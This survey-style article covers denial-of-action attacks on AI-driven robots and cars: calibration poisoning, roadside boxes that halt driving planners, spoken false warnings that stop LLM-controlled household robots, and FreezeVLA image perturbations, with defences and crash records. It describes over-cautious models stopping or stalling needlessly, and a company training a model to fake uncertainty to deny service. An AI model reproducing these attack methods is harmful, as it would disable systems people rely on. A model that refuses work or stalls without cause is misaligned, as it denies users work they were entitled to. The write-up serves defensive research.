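In the earlier example with 19 calibration cases and ε = 0.1, the threshold is the 18th smallest misfit score. Suppose someone labels two blankets as children, although the model was almost certain that both were blankets. Their misfit scores are then close to 1 and rank 18th and 19th. The threshold rises to nearly 1, so the robot keeps almost every answer and asks about almost everything.

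A larger calibration set makes this harder. With 1,000 cases and ε = 0.1, the attacker needs 100 such labels. At ε = 0.01, ten are enough, because the threshold is the tenth largest score. A designer who lowers the error rate for safety therefore makes the robot easier to stop by poisoning.

The risk also grows when many parties contribute calibration data. *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (2026) describes malicious participants who report the highest possible misfit scores, which makes the prediction intervals uselessly wide. A company that pooled scores from robots in customers' homes would have to guard against this attack.

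Poisoned training data makes the model worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Calibration can usually restore the target coverage, as with any weak model, but the robot then asks for help more often.

The attacker may even be the company that runs the model. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) describes how such a company could train its model to be unsure about chosen inputs and then cite that uncertainty to deny service. The company would not need to poison data or alter images.

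### How protection against missed answers can raise the help rate

*Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (Scholten and Günnemann, 2024) defines two forms of protection. A prediction set has coverage reliability if an attacker, within stated limits, cannot remove an answer from it, and size reliability if the attacker cannot add one. A robot needs the first so that an attacker cannot hide a child from the safety checker, and the second so that an attacker cannot make a blanket look like a possible child.

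Many defences aim only to keep the right answer in the prediction set. They do this by enlarging the set, which is also the goal of an attacker who wants to stop the robot. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) states that conservative robust sets are "necessarily larger than non-robust sets".

The robust method allows for a chosen number of wrong labels in the calibration data. In a CIFAR-10 test with a small calibration set, two maliciously changed labels reduced the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction from 89.7% to 85.9%. The robust method kept coverage at 90.1%, but the average prediction set for clean images grew from 1.41 answers to 1.62.

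Zargarbashi and colleagues call this difference minor, but it could matter for a robot. If every extra answer went into a set that had held only one answer, the robot would ask about 21 more images in every 100. With stronger protection, which allowed for slight changes to every calibration image, the average set grew to as many as 7.32 of the ten classes. A robot using sets that large would have most of the problems a successful attack causes, even if nobody ever attacked it.

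The language-model study shows the same problem. A defence against the misleading pressure made wrong actions less likely, but it increased the average set size from 2.44 to 3.31 out of four options. With the defence, the system acted alone on 2.6% of questions, down from 9.2%, and referred the rest to a person.

Cresswell (2025) notes in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* that people are more accurate when they receive smaller prediction sets. An attack that enlarges the sets could therefore increase both the number of help requests and the share of wrong replies.

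### Does adversarial training help?

Researchers disagree about how well adversarial training protects confidence scores. Galil and El-Yaniv tested their attack on an adversarially trained model and concluded that standard adversarial training gives no significant protection. In a 2024 paper, Ledda and colleagues examined several such models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and concluded that they resist attacks on uncertainty.

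Galil and El-Yaniv measured whether right answers still scored higher than wrong ones, whereas Ledda and colleagues measured how far an attacker could move the uncertainty. Ledda and colleagues explain that adversarial training narrows this range partly by making the model less confident from the start. The PGD model in the table above fits this explanation, since its sets barely grew under attack but were already large for clean images.

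Better accuracy under attack does not guarantee smaller sets either. Liu and colleagues compared standard adversarial training with MART, a later method, on attacked CIFAR-10 images. MART raised accuracy from 47.8% to 48.7%, but the average set grew from 2.54 to 3.07 answers. MART produced larger sets on all four image collections they tested, while TRADES, another later method, did so on only one.

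Adversarial training can also make prediction sets smaller when attacks occur, and *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) offers a theoretical explanation. But a robot sees clean images most of the time, so its designer should compare the help rate on clean images as well as on attacked ones.

### Methods that limit both kinds of change

Scholten and Günnemann protect prediction sets against calibration poisoning by taking a vote.

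1. They split the calibration data into 22 groups, using a rule based on each image's content, so that one altered label affects only one group.
2. They calculate a separate threshold for each group. A new image therefore gets 22 prediction sets.
3. The final set keeps only the answers that appear in enough of these sets. For 90% coverage, their formula requires at least 18 of the 22.

An attacker has to corrupt 18 groups to add an answer that appears in none of the sets, but only five to remove an answer that appears in all of them. The method is therefore better at preventing needless questions than at preventing missed answers.

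On CIFAR-10, Scholten and Günnemann could guarantee for over 87% of the prediction sets that an attacker who poisoned up to 15 calibration examples had not added an answer. For over 93% of the sets, they could guarantee that an attacker who poisoned up to four had not removed one. The protection did not make the sets large, since they held 0.94 answers on average. But an average below one means that at least 6% of the sets were empty, and a robot would have to ask or stop in those cases.

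Protection against poisoned training data was weaker and took more computation. It required training 100 classifiers on separate parts of the data, and the average set grew to 3.18 answers. With four poisoned training images, just over 34% of the sets were guaranteed not to lose an answer. Scholten and Günnemann also warn that splitting larger and more complex datasets reduces accuracy.

The vote does not protect against changes to the images the robot sees while working. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) addresses these by calculating two sets for each image. The conservative set contains every answer that a change within the attacker's limit could add to the prediction set, and the restrictive set contains only answers that no such change could remove. The actual prediction set therefore always includes the restrictive set and stays within the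 conservative one.

The paper uses the two sets to calculate how far an attack could raise or lower coverage. A robot designer could also use them to calculate an upper limit on the number of help requests an attack could force. If both sets contain the same single answer, no permitted change to that image can make the robot ask for help. The designer could count how many recorded images pass this test, although the result wouldn't apply to larger changes.

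### How much of this applies to robots?

All the set-size results above come from image classifiers or language models that answer multiple-choice questions. Recent attacks on robots have mainly aimed to make them fail their tasks, rather than to raise their measured uncertainty. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) tested two models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. A textured ball three centimetres wide reduced their average success rates by 31% to 40% across 13 tasks. *BadWAM* (2026) also defines the attacker's main goal as task failure. A robot that failed may have moved wrongly without hesitating, so these results do not show how often an attack would make it ask for help.

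*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) is the closest study of a complete system. It examines a language-model agent that reads a machine's sensors and orders maintenance. A safety checker compares each prediction of the machine's remaining life with simple physical rules. The prediction should never rise, and should fall by at most one operating cycle for each cycle the machine runs. If a prediction breaks these rules by more than a calibrated margin, the checker stops the agent and refers the decision to a person.

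On NASA data about jet engines, the checker referred only 2.7% of clean sensor readings and reduced a covert attacker's reach on healthy machines from 52.9% to 4.6%. However, an attacker who cannot change a decision may still force the checker to refer it to a person, which stops the agent from doing useful work. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore treat this forced abstention as an attacker's goal in its own right. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) similarly reports that false warnings can stop software agents from acting.

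Most of the image attacks assume that the attacker can change individual pixels before the classifier receives them. Someone with that access could more easily disconnect the camera, but raising the uncertainty is harder to notice because the robot sends what looks like an ordinary help request and the operator sees an ordinary picture of a blanket. The attack would also have to keep working as the robot moved and took new pictures, which tests on single images do not measure.

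A more direct test would be to attack the images from a robot's own cameras while keeping its threshold calibrated on clean images. Researchers could then count how many more tasks led to a help request, and how often the robot acted on a wrong answer instead.

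## Can ordinary objects and false warnings halt a robot?

In simulation, robots have been stopped by boxes left beside a road and by short false warnings. An attacker needs no access to the robot's software or to the pixels of its camera images for either attack. Both attacks exploit rules that also prevent accidents, so removing the rules would stop the attacks but make accidents more likely.

### Blocking a lane without putting anything in it

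In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for ways to stop a driverless car with things that seem harmless. Their attacker may leave a cardboard box beside the road, park a bicycle, stand on the pavement or drive another car normally. They excluded obstacles placed directly in the car's path, because any car should stop for those.

One of the flaws they found was in Apollo, the open-source driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. Its planner keeps 0.4 m clear of stationary objects on each side of the car, which it assumes to be 2.11 m wide. Between two objects it therefore needs a gap of

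2.11 + 2 × 0.4 = 2.91 m.

Some urban lanes are only 2.7 m wide. If a box stands just outside each edge of such a lane, the planner classifies the lane as blocked, although it is empty and the car could pass with almost 0.3 m to spare on each side. On a single-lane road, the car stops and stays there. In a lane 3 m wide, the same boxes would have no effect.

Autoware, another open-source system, has a similar rule with a margin of 1.2 m, so a car 2 m wide needs a gap of 4.4 m, wider than an ordinary motorway lane. In simulation, the car stopped about 10 m before two boxes that were clearly off the road and was still there half an hour later. Wan and colleagues also drove a real car by hand along a 3.5 m lane marked out in a car park, with a box and a bin beside it. When they ran the recorded sensor data through Autoware, its planner produced a decision to stop in every frame.

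### How the search found nine flaws

Wan and colleagues built a testing tool, PlanFuzz, which searches for harmless scenes that make a planner give up. It is meant for developers because it needs the planner's source code.

1. A developer writes down what the car should do in a given situation. For example, it should keep driving if every stationary object is off the road.
2. The tool adds objects at random and moves any that break the condition to the nearest allowed position. A box that lands in the lane goes to the roadside.
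3. The tool runs the planner and measures how close it came to the wrong decision. In the lane example, this includes the difference between the free width and the width of the car.
4. It keeps the scenes that came closest, changes and recombines them, and repeats the process until the planner makes the wrong decision or the search stops improving.

The third step matters because a planner's output is usually just "go" or "stop", which doesn't show whether moving a box has brought the car closer to stopping. Replacing this guidance with random sampling made the search take 4.5 times as long on average. A general-purpose testing tool found none of the flaws in 24 hours.

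The researchers tested the planners of Apollo 3.0, Apollo 5.0 and Autoware and found nine flaws. They gave the planners the exact position and type of every added object, so sensor errors cannot explain the results.

| Situation | What triggered the flaw | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Following a lane | Objects beside the lane (Apollo and Autoware) | Permanent stop |
| Following a lane | A vehicle moving in another lane (Autoware) | Emergency stop |
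| Changing lanes | A car following close behind (Apollo) | The car never changes lanes |
| Passing a stopped vehicle | An object off the road, or another vehicle in front of the stopped one (Apollo, two flaws) | Permanent stop |
| Crossing at traffic lights | A pedestrian standing nearby or walking away (Apollo, two flaws) | Permanent or emergency stop |
| Crossing at a stop sign | Parked bicycles off the road (Apollo) | Permanent stop |

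The stop-sign flaw comes from a sensible rule. At a four-way stop, Apollo lets every vehicle and bicycle that arrived earlier go first. But it also counted parked bicycles, and because they never left, the car waited forever at an otherwise empty junction.

Wan and colleagues think only one of the nine flaws was a programming error. They attribute the other eight to cautious settings or logic, which are harder to change because the caution may be necessary elsewhere. One remedy they suggest is a margin that shrinks as the car slows down. With a margin of 0.25 m at walking pace, for example, the car would need a gap of 2.61 m and could drive between the boxes in the 2.7 m lane.

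The flaws in Apollo 5.0 were still present in version 6.0, the latest at the time. Wan and colleagues could not test the planners of commercial robotaxis, whose code is not public, but they cite a passenger's video of a Waymo car stuck for more than ten minutes near traffic cones that were not blocking its way. The car's display showed its surroundings correctly, so the researchers suspect the planner, but the cause is unknown. The car contacted remote staff twice, which made the problem worse.

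### Bins that look like pedestrians

Ordinary objects can also stop a car by confusing its perception. *Natural Adversaries* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested Apollo 7.0 in simulation with bins, benches, trees and other street objects, placed according to published guidelines for public roads. A search for placements that would cause violations made the car break 15 of 24 traffic laws, mostly because it hesitated or failed to proceed.

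The car sometimes mistook a bin for a pedestrian and waited for it to move. Other arrangements made it detect a red or yellow traffic light that wasn't there, which could leave it waiting indefinitely. One arrangement made a red light appear green, so the same kind of attack can also cause a car to miss a hazard.

Sun and colleagues divided the 24 laws into 82 specific violations, and Apollo committed seven of these even on an ordinary road with no added objects. Their search produced 13 with one added object and about 20 with seven. An earlier version of Autoware mistook bins and mailboxes for pedestrians, although the researchers did not test whether these mistakes would stop the car.

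These results show that a better planner alone would not prevent needless stops, because even a car that plans perfectly will wait for a bin that it has classified as a person. They leave open whether Baidu has fixed the planning flaws from 2022.

### False warnings in a robot's transcript

Many robots that use language models receive a transcript of nearby speech so people can talk to them. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) tested whether short false warnings in this transcript would halt a simulated household robot. At each decision, a model received a computer-generated picture of a room, a task such as fetching a baby's bottle, and the transcript. It chose one of 25 actions, including moving, picking things up, stopping, alerting a person and acknowledging a message.

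An attacker could play the warnings through a cheap loudspeaker or tamper with a transcription service that many robots share. The researchers did neither and inserted the text directly, so their results show how models respond to a warning, but not how often a real microphone would pick it up.

The four models tested were Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5-Nano, InternVL3.5-38B and Qwen3-VL-32B. Without any defence, they stopped the robot for 9.6% to 40.4% of the warnings, depending on the model, and in fewer than 0.5% of trials without a warning. With only the five most effective phrases, the average stop rate was 67.6%.

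Direct commands to stop halted the robot more often than descriptions of a hazard did. Descriptions were least effective when the robot could check them with its camera. Across all models and prompts, a warning about a spill on the floor stopped the robot in 2.4% of trials, compared with 10.9% for a warning about a fault inside the machine, which would not be visible on camera.

In Qwen3-VL at least, the tendency to stop too easily seems to come from a general tendency to follow instructions rather than from safety training. Steinberg and Gal tested a version of the model with the effects of safety training removed. It stopped in 14.5% of trials, compared with 13.8% for the normal version.

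The attack was more effective in conversation. Over four turns, with the model able to see its earlier replies, undefended Qwen3-VL stopped on 87% of the turns that contained a warning, compared with 28% for isolated decisions. For InternVL, the rate rose from 18% to 78%. Once a model has reasoned about a possible danger, it seems more likely to stop at the next warning.

### Why varied warnings work better than repeated ones

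Steinberg and Gal also compared one warning with two or three, either identical or different. The table shows how often the robot stopped when the warnings used the six most effective phrases.

| Warnings | Gemini | GPT | InternVL | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 74% | 65% | 38% | 70% |
| The same one twice | 75% | 69% | 36% | 46% |
| Two different ones | 78% | 97% | 66% | 90% |
| The same one three times | 80% | 59% | 29% | 43% |
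| Three different ones | 98% | 96% | 79% | 90% |

Repeating a warning made little difference or reduced the number of stops, whereas using different warnings increased it for every model. Steinberg and Gal say that two different warnings are at least twice as effective as one repeated warning, but in this table the advantage ranges from almost nothing for Gemini to about double for Qwen.

Their explanation is that the models treat different warnings as independent evidence of the same emergency. Suppose a hazard is present at one moment in 1,000, and a warning is 50 times as likely when a hazard is present as when it isn't. One warning raises the probability of a hazard to about 5%, and a second, independent one raises it to 71%. Hearing the same person repeat the warning raises the probability much less, because someone who was mistaken the first time will probably still be mistaken.

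This reasoning is sound when the warnings are independent, and safety engineers rely on it when they combine several sensors. But two different phrases from one hidden loudspeaker are no more independent than one phrase played twice, and the transcript does not show that they share a source.

A simpler explanation is that more phrases give the attacker more chances to find one that works. The researchers tested this by pairing a command with either another command or a description of a hazard. A single command stopped the robot in 19.5% of trials, and a description in 5.2%. If the phrases acted independently, two commands would stop it in about 35% of trials, and a command plus a description in about 24%. The measured rates were 28% for two commands and 31% for the mixed pair. The mixed pair exceeded its predicted rate, which supports the idea that the models combine evidence. Steinberg and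 Gal still call this a hypothesis because they did not examine what happens inside the models.

### What happens when the prompt says to distrust audio

Steinberg and Gal tested seven versions of the robot's prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each task. One of the seven is the ordinary prompt, which treats audio as trustworthy, though they call it a defence too. The table shows results for the five most effective phrases. "Any disruption" includes hard stops, needless alerts to people, and acknowledgements that replace useful actions. The first two columns of figures are averages over the four models.

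| Instruction in the prompt | Hard stops | Any disruption | Any disruption, Qwen only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary prompt) | 67.6% | 72% | 96% |
| Obey only a registered voice | 57.8% | 70% | 100% |
| Compare the warning with the camera image | 30.6% | 50% | 86% |
| Be cautious and alert the operator, but don't stop | 24.2% | 53% | 100% |
| Work through a list of checks first | 22.0% | 42% | 100% |
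| Do not act on audio | 11.7% | 41% | 98% |
| Wait for three consistent warnings | 9.1% | 41% | 87% |

Telling the models to distrust audio cut hard stops from 67.6% to 11.7%. But in 88% of trials, Qwen then used up a turn acknowledging the warning instead of continuing its task, typically by replying that it had heard the alert and would not act on it. Including hard stops, the attack disrupted 98% of Qwen's trials.

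The attack accounts for only part of that figure, because Qwen often stalled under this prompt even without a warning. Steinberg and Gal attribute an increase of 31.5 percentage points to the attack. This implies that the robot wasted about two-thirds of its decisions without any attack, so the defence itself caused much of the waste.

The researchers conclude that defences change the form of the disruption but do not remove it, which fits the results for Qwen but not for every model. With the instruction to distrust audio, total disruption fell from 77% to 5% for Gemini and from 70% to 27% for GPT-5-Nano.

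More generally, the same instruction makes a robot ignore real warnings. When given the instruction, all four models responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards, and GPT-5-Nano responded to 0.6%. The instruction may not account for all of this, because descriptions of hazards seldom stopped the robots in the study as a whole. But a robot that follows the instruction would keep moving if someone shouted that a child was behind it.

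No wording of the instructions can make a robot reliably ignore false warnings and obey true ones, because the two can be identical as text. Telling the model to wait for three warnings led to the fewest hard stops, but an attacker who knows the rule can send three, and a person in an emergency may shout only once. Telling it to obey only a registered voice achieved little because a model can't recognize a voice from a transcript.

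### Freezing a robot without a warning

A robot can also stop when there is no apparent danger. In *FreezeVLA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked vision-language-action models, which turn a camera image and an instruction directly into movements. These models can output a signal that means "no further movement". The researchers altered images slightly so that the model would output this signal whatever the instruction.

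The attack succeeded in 76.2% of cases on average across three models and four sets of simulated tasks. The rate was 95.4% for OpenVLA, 73.3% for SpatialVLA and 59.8% for π₀. Random changes of the same size hardly affected two of the models and froze OpenVLA in only 8.3% of cases, so the attack's success depended on careful optimisation.

The spoken attack gives a model a believable reason to stop, but the altered image stops it without one, so a prompt about how to judge warnings would not help. A supervisor may also fail to notice the attack, because a frozen robot looks much like one that has finished its task or is on standby.

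As the previous section noted, image attacks may stop working as the robot moves and its view changes. Freezing the robot partly avoids this problem, because a robot that stays still keeps seeing much the same scene. However, Wang and colleagues needed full access to the model's inner workings and tested the attack only in simulation. Someone with a loudspeaker and no technical knowledge could attempt the spoken attack.

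*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) classifies both attacks as "denial of action", separate from attacks that overload a model with unnecessary computation. A limit on computing time can contain an overload, but it does not help when the model selects inaction quickly and with little computation.

### Checking who is speaking

Steinberg and Gal recommend defences outside the prompt, such as checking the speaker's voice before the transcript reaches the model, but they did not test any. One of their comparisons suggests that identifying the speaker is not enough if the model still decides what to do with that information. In some trials, the transcript marked the operator as verified and the source of the warning as unknown. Across all phrases and prompts, this labelling reduced InternVL's hard stops from 11.8% to 4.9%, but Gemini and Qwen stopped slightly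 more often. A more reliable design would prevent unverified speech from affecting the decision to stop.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Piggybacking on Perception*, tested a check of this kind on software agents that take spoken commands. Their attacker plays hidden commands while the user is talking. The defence separates the two sounds, compares the voices, and blocks the input if the second sound comes from a different speaker and contains meaningful words. It cut the average success rate of ten types of attack from 49% to 14%.

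The check wrongly blocked at most 1.5% of harmless instructions at a station, in traffic, on a bus and in a park. It blocked 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a meeting room with several people talking. It is also less reliable when an attacker replays or clones the user's voice.

That study tested attacks meant to make agents carry out harmful commands, not attacks meant to make agents stop. The difference matters for robots because a genuine warning often comes from a stranger. If a visitor shouts that a child is behind the robot, the check would detect meaningful words in an unfamiliar voice and might block them. A company can reasonably restrict who may give a robot a new task, but anyone nearby should be able to warn it.

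*From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions*, a 2026 survey of voice-controlled agents, notes that filtering out background speech does not show who is speaking or whether that person is allowed to trigger an action. A robot could therefore require a verified voice for new tasks but let any voice make it slow down and look around. An attacker could still delay the robot, but could not keep it stopped with words alone if its other sensors found nothing wrong.

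*SoK* (2025), a review of humanoid security, describes the closest test on a physical robot. The software tested sets permissions for each of a robot's communication channels, including speech and remote control. On a TIAGo, a wheeled robot with an arm, it blocked unauthorised commands within about 0.8 to 1.2 seconds and also put the robot into a safe mode. If that mode means standing still, an attacker could halt the robot by sending unauthorised commands.

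### Independent sensors and separate stop circuits

A robot can test some warnings against sensors that the attacker does not control. Steinberg and Gal point out that their models could not read the motor's temperature, so they could not disprove a claim about overheating. A temperature sensor would settle that question. Cameras are less dependable if a language model interprets the picture. Telling the models to compare warnings with the camera image helped three of them, but it raised InternVL's hard stops from 45% to 71%.

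*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) describes a check for altered images that compares where the robot appears in the picture with where its joint sensors place it. A real robot arm put a toy duck in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts normally, in 5 of 20 when an attacker added a printed pattern to the scene, and in 16 of 20 with both the pattern and the check. The check detected all 20 attacks. These attacks disrupted the arm's task, so the result does not show that the check would detect an image made to freeze the arm.

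If a car refuses to pass between two boxes, the developer has to change its planning rule. Extra sensors would not help, because the existing ones are correctly reporting real boxes.

A separate interlock is a simple circuit that stops a machine when a sensor detects a person too close or someone presses a button. It does not depend on a language model, so a false warning in the transcript cannot trigger it. Designers could then let the model give less weight to unverified speech, since the robot would still stop for a person within the sensor's range. Spoken warnings would still be needed for dangers a distance sensor would not detect, such as a gas leak or a child around a corner.

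Steinberg and Gal suggested interlocks but did not test whether interlocks would let a robot safely ignore false warnings. An interlock also cannot restart a robot that its own model has stopped. Similarly, the survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) points out that some safety monitors act only at the last stage, just before a robot moves. By the time such a monitor detects a problem, an attack at an earlier stage may already have made the robot unavailable. The robot therefore also needs a way to resume work, such as a limit on how long an unconfirmed warning can stop it.

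## What goes wrong when designers turn the caution down?

A change that stops a robot from reacting to false alarms can also stop it from reacting to real hazards. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, after the company had programmed it to wait a second before braking hard. Too much caution can also lead to missed hazards, because people may switch off a safeguard that gets in their way. Recent figures show that robotaxis have had few crashes but have repeatedly failed to stop, or to stay stopped, for school buses and road closures.

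### How the Tempe car held back its brakes

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a main road, away from any crosswalk. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's final report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), explains how the software handled emergencies.

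Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. The car could brake at about 9 m/s². In an emergency, the software followed these steps.

1. It held back the brakes for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for a way round it. It did not alert the operator.
2. If braking within the limits could still prevent a crash after that second, it braked.
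3. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. It did not brake hard just to make the crash less severe.

Uber said it added the pause because false alarms could make the car manoeuvre violently for no reason. This was a real concern, since a car that brakes hard without warning may be hit from behind. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's cars had 37 other crashes and incidents in self-driving mode. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not report how many of these 25 followed needless braking.

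| Seconds before impact | Speed | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | Detected the woman and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 44.6 mph | Reclassified her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 44.8 mph | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" |
| 2.6 | 44.6 mph | Classified her as a bicycle, then predicted that it would stay in the next lane |
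| 1.5 | 43.8 mph | Classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer round it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | Predicted a collision with a bicycle and began the one-second pause |
| 0.2 | 40.5 mph | Ended the pause, sounded the alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 mph | Handed over control as the operator turned the wheel |

### How much difference did the pause make?

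The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 m from the woman when the pause began. If the software had started braking at once but kept to its own limits, the car would still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph, because the braking would have built up slowly. Uber later raised the limit on that build-up to 20 m/s³. With the higher limit and no pause, the car would have hit her at 20 to 25 mph, with about a third of the energy it had in the actual crash.

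An earlier reaction would have helped more. The car was 74 m from the woman 3.9 seconds before impact, and steady braking at 2.7 m/s² would have stopped it within that distance. The software discarded her previous positions whenever it reclassified her, so it could not detect that she was crossing. It also treated unknown objects as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. Uber's software therefore kept driving when it was uncertain, unlike the cautious systems described earlier, which stop.

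Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because the Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

That left the operator as the main protection. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one about five months before the crash.

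The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. It accepted that a brief pause "may be reasonable from a technical perspective", but found that not braking when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk. Because Uber made the software less likely to brake while also removing other protections that might have caught its mistakes, the crash isn't evidence against every attempt to filter out false alarms.

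### Why people switch off machine guards

Factory machines have guards that keep people away from moving parts, and many guards stop the machine when opened. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* describes a 2020–2022 survey by Germany's statutory accident insurance system. The 839 respondents were mostly safety specialists, not machine operators. On average, they estimated that people bypassed the safeguards on 27.2% of machines, including 10% where the bypass was permanent.

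An earlier German study, which DGUV also describes, consulted about 1,000 experts and put the share at 37% or more. The two studies questioned different groups, so the later study's lower figure doesn't prove that the practice has declined. However, 57% of the later respondents believed it had.

The later survey also asked which safeguards people bypass most.

| Type of safeguard | Respondents who said people bypass it often or permanently |
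|---|---|
| Movable guard, such as a door that stops the machine when open | 45.4% |
| Fixed guard, such as a fence | 32.1% |
| Protective device, such as a light barrier | 14.9% |

DGUV attributes the last figure to workers finding protective devices less of a hindrance. Respondents said people bypass safeguards most often when clearing faults (63%), setting up machines (52%) and repairing them (51%). These jobs often require someone to watch a moving part closely. If the manufacturer provides no safe way to do that, the worker has a reason to bypass the guard.

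About a quarter of respondents knew of an accident caused by a bypassed safeguard. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) repeats an estimate that such accidents cause about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany. A permanent bypass is especially dangerous because other workers may not know about it.

These findings support reducing false stops, as long as the protection remains. When the survey asked what would prevent tampering, 72% of respondents chose intelligent safeguards, such as cameras that can tell a person from a machine part. A household robot that stops for every blanket may give its owner a similar reason to disable the safety checker, which would then no longer protect children.

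### What the robotaxi record shows

The federal query into Waymo's school-bus fix, opened in November 2026, concerns cars that may pass a bus after slowing down or stopping. Schools in Austin documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six, according to Claims Journal. In one case, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing.

Three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another appeared to try to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways starting 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and fixes. Waymo says the construction-site incidents caused no injuries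 or collisions, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026).

Later that month, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes or failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). In both the police-signal and school-bus problems, cars may stop correctly but move off too soon. A time limit on stops, which would free a car waiting behind parked bicycles, could cause the same error if it were too short. However, no public evidence shows that Waymo shortened its stops or otherwise reduced its caution to avoid delays. The school-bus query has not yet established a cause, and in at least one case the car moved after a remote agent gave it a wrong answer.

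Overall, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, or 841 fewer, over 271 million miles through June 2026, according to the company's figures in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). That implies about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, notes that the differences were larger for pedestrians and cyclists, but advises caution about the method.

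An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a large difference, with Waymo having 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles and human drivers having 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, as ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports.

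This is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. It does not show how much of the difference comes from stopping when in doubt, because the cars also never get tired or look at a phone. To measure the effect of caution, Waymo would have to compare two versions of its software that differ only in how readily they stop.

Crash rates also leave out many errors caused by too much or too little caution. A car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone doesn't raise the crash rate, and neither does one that blocks an ambulance. The same fleet could be too cautious at dark traffic signals and not cautious enough near school buses.

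The violation counts don't give a failure rate, because nobody has published how many stopped buses the cars met. The 25 violations in Austin and Atlanta would be a failure rate of 1% if the cars had met 2,500 stopped buses, but 0.01% if they had met 250,000. Stopping more often might not solve the freeway problem, since a car that stops in a fast lane creates a new hazard. The car needs to recognise the closure early enough to take another route.

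### Testing both errors on the same scenes

A developer who wants fewer false stops should run the old and new software on the same scenes and count both false stops and missed hazards, weighted by severity. The same comparison is needed for the regional blackout setting that reduces Waymo's requests for confirmation, and for prompts that tell a robot to distrust audio. Those prompts also made models ignore genuine warnings.

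Suppose a household robot encounters 100,000 scenes, of which 90 contain a minor hazard and 10 a severe one. Its developer tests a new safety checker that waits for a second camera image before stopping the robot. A false stop counts as a loss of 1, a missed minor hazard as 20 and a missed severe hazard as 100,000.

| Expected result per 100,000 scenes | Old checker | New checker |
|---|---|---|
| False stops | 4,995 | 999 |
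| Minor hazards missed | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Severe hazards missed | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| All hazards missed | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Total loss | 15,031 | 31,017 |

The new checker makes fewer errors of both kinds, yet it doubles the loss because it misses more of the severe hazards. It would be the better choice only if missing a severe hazard were less than about 20,000 times as bad as a false stop. If each false stop wastes one minute, 20,000 of them add up to about two weeks of waiting.

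Testing both versions on the same scenes makes the comparison fair and shows which scenes the new version handles worse. Suppose the old checker misses 5 of 500 severe test hazards and the new one misses 15, including 12 that the old one caught. The developer can examine those 12 for a shared cause, such as poor light.

The test needs many dangerous scenes, because a flawed checker can easily get through a small sample without a failure. To be 95% confident that a checker misses fewer than one severe hazard in 1,000, a developer needs about 3,000 independent, representative scenes without a miss. Dangerous scenes are rare in ordinary driving, so most have to come from simulation, staged tests or a search through old recordings.

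Uber had some of what it needed for such a test before the Tempe crash. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators had met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. After the crash, the company shortened the pause in steps, checked the effects and then removed it. It reported no increase in needless hard braking, but it was now testing at no more than 25 mph, down from up to 45 mph.

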